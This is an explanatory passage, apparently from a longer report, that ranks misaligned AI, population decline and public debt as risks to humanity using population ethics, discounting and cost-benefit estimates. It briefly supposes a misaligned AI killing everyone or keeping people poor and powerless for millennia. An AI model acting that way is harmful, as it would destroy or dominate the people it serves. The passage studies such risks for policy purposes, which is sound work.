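Douglas Elmendorf, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effects on taxes and spending. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which he had just published, examines scenarios ranging from widely shared gains to permanent mass job losses. If Congress has not prepared for these scenarios, AI could cause fiscal trouble that makes AI harder to govern.

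Rivalry between countries could make this worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that an AI race would discourage safety precautions and international cooperation. A heavily indebted power that feared decline might race harder, but the paper does not study debt, and there is no direct evidence of this effect.

### Population decline and debt as risk factors

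Population decline could increase other risks by leaving fewer people to prevent a disaster or survive one. It could also prolong a dangerous period by slowing the development of protective technology. With a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent if adequate defences took 100 years to develop and 18 per cent if they took 200.

There is good evidence that ageing raises pension costs and that debt limits what governments can spend, but nobody has measured how much either changes the chance of human extinction. The effects may also partly cancel out. Having fewer researchers would slow dangerous inventions as well as protective ones, and an older population might be less willing to go to war.

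Timing also weakens the case for treating population decline as a risk factor. If dangerous AI arrives in the next few decades, the number of researchers will depend much more on education and funding than on today's birth rate, since a child born in 2026 will not finish university until the late 2040s. Debt could affect AI policy much sooner. Population decline matters more if AI progress stalls or other dangers last for centuries.

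### Counting one catastrophe twice

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and misaligned AI kills 8 billion people in 40 of them. In ten of those 40, the catastrophe happens only because a debt crisis led a government to drop its safety rules. Preventing misalignment would avoid all 40 catastrophes, while preventing the debt crisis would avoid ten of them.

| | Catastrophes avoided | Expected lives saved |
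|---|---|---|
| Prevent misalignment | 40 | 320 million |
| Prevent the debt crisis | 10 | 80 million |
| Add the two lines | 50 | 400 million |
| Actually prevent both | 40 | 320 million |

The first two lines are each correct, but adding them counts the same ten catastrophes twice. An analyst could correct the total by assigning all ten to AI, or by splitting them equally and reporting 35 for AI and five for debt. But splitting them understates the benefit of solving the debt problem, which would avoid ten catastrophes on its own.

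A ranking can also count some ordinary costs twice if it treats unfunded pensions as damage from ageing and the borrowing that pays for them as damage from debt.

### One list or two tiers?

When judged by lasting harm to humanity, the three risks are better sorted into two tiers than ranked in one list. Misaligned AI belongs in the first tier, with dangers that could directly cause a permanent catastrophe. Public debt belongs in the second, with risk factors that make such a catastrophe more likely. Population decline also belongs mainly in the second tier for the next century, although over many centuries it could do great damage on its own.

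A second-tier risk factor that contributed to several catastrophes could matter more than a rare direct hazard, as Ord's comparison of great-power war with other risks suggests. The tiers therefore should not rank importance, and each entry needs an estimate of how much total risk would fall if people dealt with it, along with a warning not to add the estimates together.

AI would appear in both tiers, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show how even limited systems could make war and other dangers more likely. The first-tier entry should cover only misalignment, not AI progress in general, since AI that people could control might help with both population decline and public debt.

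A single ranking of the three risks is still useful to a finance ministry comparing harms over the next ten years. A debt crisis can put people out of work and close hospitals without causing an existential catastrophe, and those losses belong in the same ranking as the decade's other direct harms.

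## How does the order change with the weight given to future people?

The best-known argument for giving great weight to future people comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. Survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1 per cent might prevent nearly all of human history.

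Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him that extinction would be uniquely bad. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would regret the lost science, art and moral progress, since the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. So a person can hold this view without thinking that more people are always better.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put similar comparisons to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most wanted to prevent extinction but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the survey mentioned the long term, and to 77 per cent when respondents also had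 to assume that future life would be much better than today's.

A debt crisis would be a little worse than peace. Ten generations at 1.5 children per woman would shrink humanity by 96.5 per cent, almost as much as Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people, but nobody would die early and the population could recover. Of the three risks, only misaligned AI has much chance of causing extinction, Parfit's third outcome, this century. How much that matters depends on the weight given to the welfare of future people.

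| Whose welfare counts | Misaligned AI | Population decline | Public debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live, equally | First over very long horizons | First over a few thousand years | Last, unless it makes extinction likelier |
| Only people who exist or will exist anyway | First, unless its probability is well below 1% | Last | Second, or first if a crisis does lasting damage |
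| Everyone, discounted at 5% a year | High if the danger is near, low if it is distant | Mainly the cost of ageing | High if a crisis is near |
| The average person | Depends on how good later lives would be | Matters only if it lowers living standards | A temporary loss |

### Counting every future life equally

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives a crude estimate of how many future lives are at stake. If 10 billion people at a time lived for 100 years each over the Earth's remaining billion years, there would be about 100 million billion future lives. A 3 per cent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 3 million billion lives.

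The total view also makes depopulation a very great loss, because it counts the lives of people who are never born as lost value. Suppose the population falls from 10 billion to 350 million over 300 years and takes another 300 to recover. Compared with a steady 10 billion, there would be about 43 billion fewer lives of 100 years each, which is more than five times the number of people now alive.

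If such a decline were certain, a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI would cause a larger expected loss only over horizons longer than about 14,000 years. Someone who counts all lives equally but looks only a thousand years ahead should therefore rank population decline first. People who cite the total view as a reason to rank AI first seldom mention that the ranking depends on the time horizon.

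Low birth rates also reduce how much an AI catastrophe could destroy. If the whole world kept the American fertility rate, extinction would prevent at most the 30 billion future births that Spears and Geruso calculate, rather than Kent's 10¹⁷. Estimates for AI as large as Kent's depend on births recovering.

If we count lives over the next billion years, indirect effects can matter more than direct ones. If a debt crisis raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be a trillion lives, far more than the 43 billion lost to a temporary population decline. Debt could therefore outrank population decline because of a small effect on extinction risk that nobody has measured.

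Parfit rejected the total view because it implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. A government that accepted that conclusion could justify raising the birth rate even if everyone became much worse off.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Person-affecting views count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, says that extinction is still terrible on such a view because it kills everyone alive. But people who never come into existence lose nothing, so population decline falls to the bottom of the ranking. The only harm left to count is what ageing and slower progress do to people who will be born anyway.

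The risks from AI and debt can be roughly compared in years of life lost per person. If people have 40 years left on average, a 3 per cent chance of everyone dying means an expected loss of 1.2 years each. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a worldwide debt crisis that leaves everyone 15 per cent poorer for those 40 years. Each person would then lose six years' consumption, worth about one year of life on the valuation in the earlier growth model, so the expected loss is 0.2 years. If countries caught up within a decade, as they often have, the expected loss would be nearer 0.025 years.

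AI ranks first on these figures. If its probability is the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent, however, the loss is 0.16 years, slightly less than from the severe debt crisis. The one-in-five figure is invented, so the order of those two is uncertain.

Strict versions of this view have the odd implication that decades of heavy public borrowing would not be worse for most of the people who eventually inherited the debt. The borrowing would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and so which children are born. Most of the people who inherited the debt would never have existed under a thriftier government. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and argued in a talk about it that a policy which greatly lowers the quality of future lives is just as bad even if it is worse for no one.

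Parfit (2017) adds that on such principles it would not be wrong for everyone to choose to have no children, even though this would end human history. He calls the principles "deeply mistaken". Many people will agree with him about that case but still doubt that a couple who decide against a third child have deprived anyone of anything.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually discount later benefits, often by 3 to 5 per cent for each year of delay. This makes sense for money, which people can invest and which is worth less to them as they get richer. Discounting lives is much harder to defend. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that at a 5 per cent rate, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

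At that rate, 10 billion people living 300 years from now count for as much as about 4,400 people today, so the long-run effects of depopulation almost disappear. The whole future counts for only about as much as 20 years of present welfare. A 3 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent to a loss of 0.37 years of present welfare per person if the danger is ten years away, but less than 0.02 years if it is 75 years away. With the debt crisis in the previous example, each person would lose the equivalent of about 0.1 years if it started now and its effects never faded. AI could therefore rank above or below debt, depending on when dangerous systems arrive.

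Of the three invented risks used earlier, the small chance of losing everything ranks last at a discount rate of 5 per cent and first only at rates below about 0.16 per cent. An analyst who picks a standard rate from an economics textbook has therefore largely decided the ranking before looking at any evidence about AI.

### Valuing average welfare

Another approach is to judge outcomes by how well off people are on average, regardless of how many there are. Population decline then matters only if it lowers living standards, for instance because fewer people produce fewer ideas. A debt crisis would lower the average for some years.

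Extinction is harder to rank. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, ending humanity lowers it only if later generations would have had better lives than earlier ones or if the catastrophe cuts existing lives short. A misaligned AI that kept people alive but poor and powerless for thousands of years could be worse than one that killed them, because each miserable generation would lower the average.

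Parfit thought that this view, too, had absurd implications. For example, in a world where everyone suffers terribly, adding people who suffer slightly less would raise the average and so count as an improvement. He hoped someone would find a theory, which he called Theory X, that avoided all of these problems, and admitted that he had not found it. A ranking that depends on only one of the four views is therefore weakly supported.

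### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that preventing extinction may be worth much less than it seems, even if every future life counts equally. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that Ord developed. Each century of human life is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

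expected future = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The expected future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. That raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all the later ones. The gain is:

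f × r × (v ÷ r) = fv

The two r's cancel because a higher risk gives people more danger to remove now but makes later centuries less likely to happen. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Removing it completely is worth only one century, because the danger returns in the next.

This can change the order of the three risks. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20 per cent risk this century, so that removing AI's share would be worth 0.5v. If the six-century dip in population described above started now, it would lose about 2v on the total view, even after allowing for the chance that humanity does not survive that long. Someone who expects a 20 per cent risk in every century should therefore worry more about population decline than about AI.

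Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to preventing extinction. If the value of each century rises by a constant amount, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth only five-ninths of v, and would need institutions that last for ever.

### Will the danger pass?

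The main reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when it has learned to build dangerous technologies but not yet to control them. If it survives, the danger falls and a very long future follows. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent a century during the perilous period.

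| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If both hold, AI easily ranks first. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, removing AI's half of this century's risk would be worth about 80v, far more than any loss from the population dip.

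One argument for expecting such safety is that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united, as Ord hopes. Thorstad answers that even perfect unity would not be enough. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, which is well short of the change the argument needs. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards the Earth.

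Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most here, that a well-behaved AI might end the perilous period by managing the other risks. If so, the danger from misalignment is concentrated in one transition, and surviving it would be worth a great deal. This is possible, but the technology that causes the danger would also have to end it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, argues that nobody needs to be confident of a long future. If the most favourable case in the table has even a one in ten chance, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth at least 16v. The paper also suggests that even a constant risk could be far below the 0.1 per cent a year that some economists assume. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally credible, the expected future is about 5,500 years. That is the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year, which is much closer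 to the lower rate.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats one value of r as known. It also means most of the value comes from the most optimistic case, for which there is the least evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of preventing extinction well below leading estimates. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

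### The case from present lives alone

AI risk can rank high without these arguments about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17 per cent risk over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

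They propose spending up to $400 billion over the decade on measures against all three dangers, and assume that these measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per statistical life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit would be $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years still leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

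Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI, so their result doesn't test AI spending by itself. By the same conservative figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. On the superforecasters' much lower probability, it would have to remove about a sixtieth of the decade's extinction risk from AI to do so. That seems achievable, but nobody has shown that it is.

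Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because the longtermist one would demand too much of governments. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk anyway, because the cheapest measures are also the most effective. Governments could add refuges for rebuilding civilisation if citizens wanted to pay for them, and five dollars from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

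*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a larger figure for AI alone. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's American output per head. Spread over twenty years, that sum could justify spending about 5 per cent of output a year.

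Spending that much would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year. Because these numbers are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4 per cent.

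But in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. By Jones's rough formula, spending nothing is best in the main example if the risk over the decade is below about a third of 1 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent covers most of a century, so if they are right, the best amount in Jones's model is zero.

Shulman and Thornley reach a different answer mainly because they assume the first measures work much better. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would remove about half a per cent of the risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to remove about 5 per cent of the combined risk. Finding out what safety research achieves could narrow the disagreement, even if the weight given to future people remained unsettled.

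Jones's figure, too, covers more than misalignment. He told Gilson (2026) that he worries both about people using AI to make a deadly virus and about a superintelligent system wiping people out. A focus on present lives also makes both AI's benefits and its dangers more important. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) points out that a person can die of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. That reasoning can justify building AI despite a serious chance of extinction, and Parfit would say it leaves out what makes extinction different.

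The public seems to want something in between. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American puts the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and would spend 11 per cent of the world's income on reducing it. Yet Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. They said the chance of extinction would need to be 30 per cent for prevention to become the top priority. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by losses did not change the ranking.

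### Tiny chances of vast losses

Physicists faced a version of this problem when they considered whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. One group argued that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over ten years and called this safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's 6 billion people, which gave an expected death toll of up to 120. The head of a safety panel called such a calculation "absurd", but Kent replied that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

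Kent used British rules for radioactive waste to conclude that an acceptable risk of destroying the world must be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future lives lowered the limit to 10⁻²², which is ten million times stricter. He accepts that critics may think such limits would stop nearly all progress. Risks this small also can't be checked by experiment.

Estimates for AI are many orders of magnitude larger, but the *change* in risk from any one action could still be tiny. Using Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, someone could claim that one extra birth makes extinction less likely by one part in a million billion, and so saves 100 lives. Someone else could claim the same for a small cut in public debt or an hour of AI safety research. No one can tell which claim is true, or whether the action makes extinction slightly more likely instead.

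Analysts could extend Cremer and Kemp's plausibility threshold to claimed changes in risk, and ignore any that are too small to assess with evidence. That limit is hard to place exactly, but the change of 1 in 65,000 that would justify $10 billion of AI safety work is at least large enough for people to debate using what they know about particular systems and safeguards.
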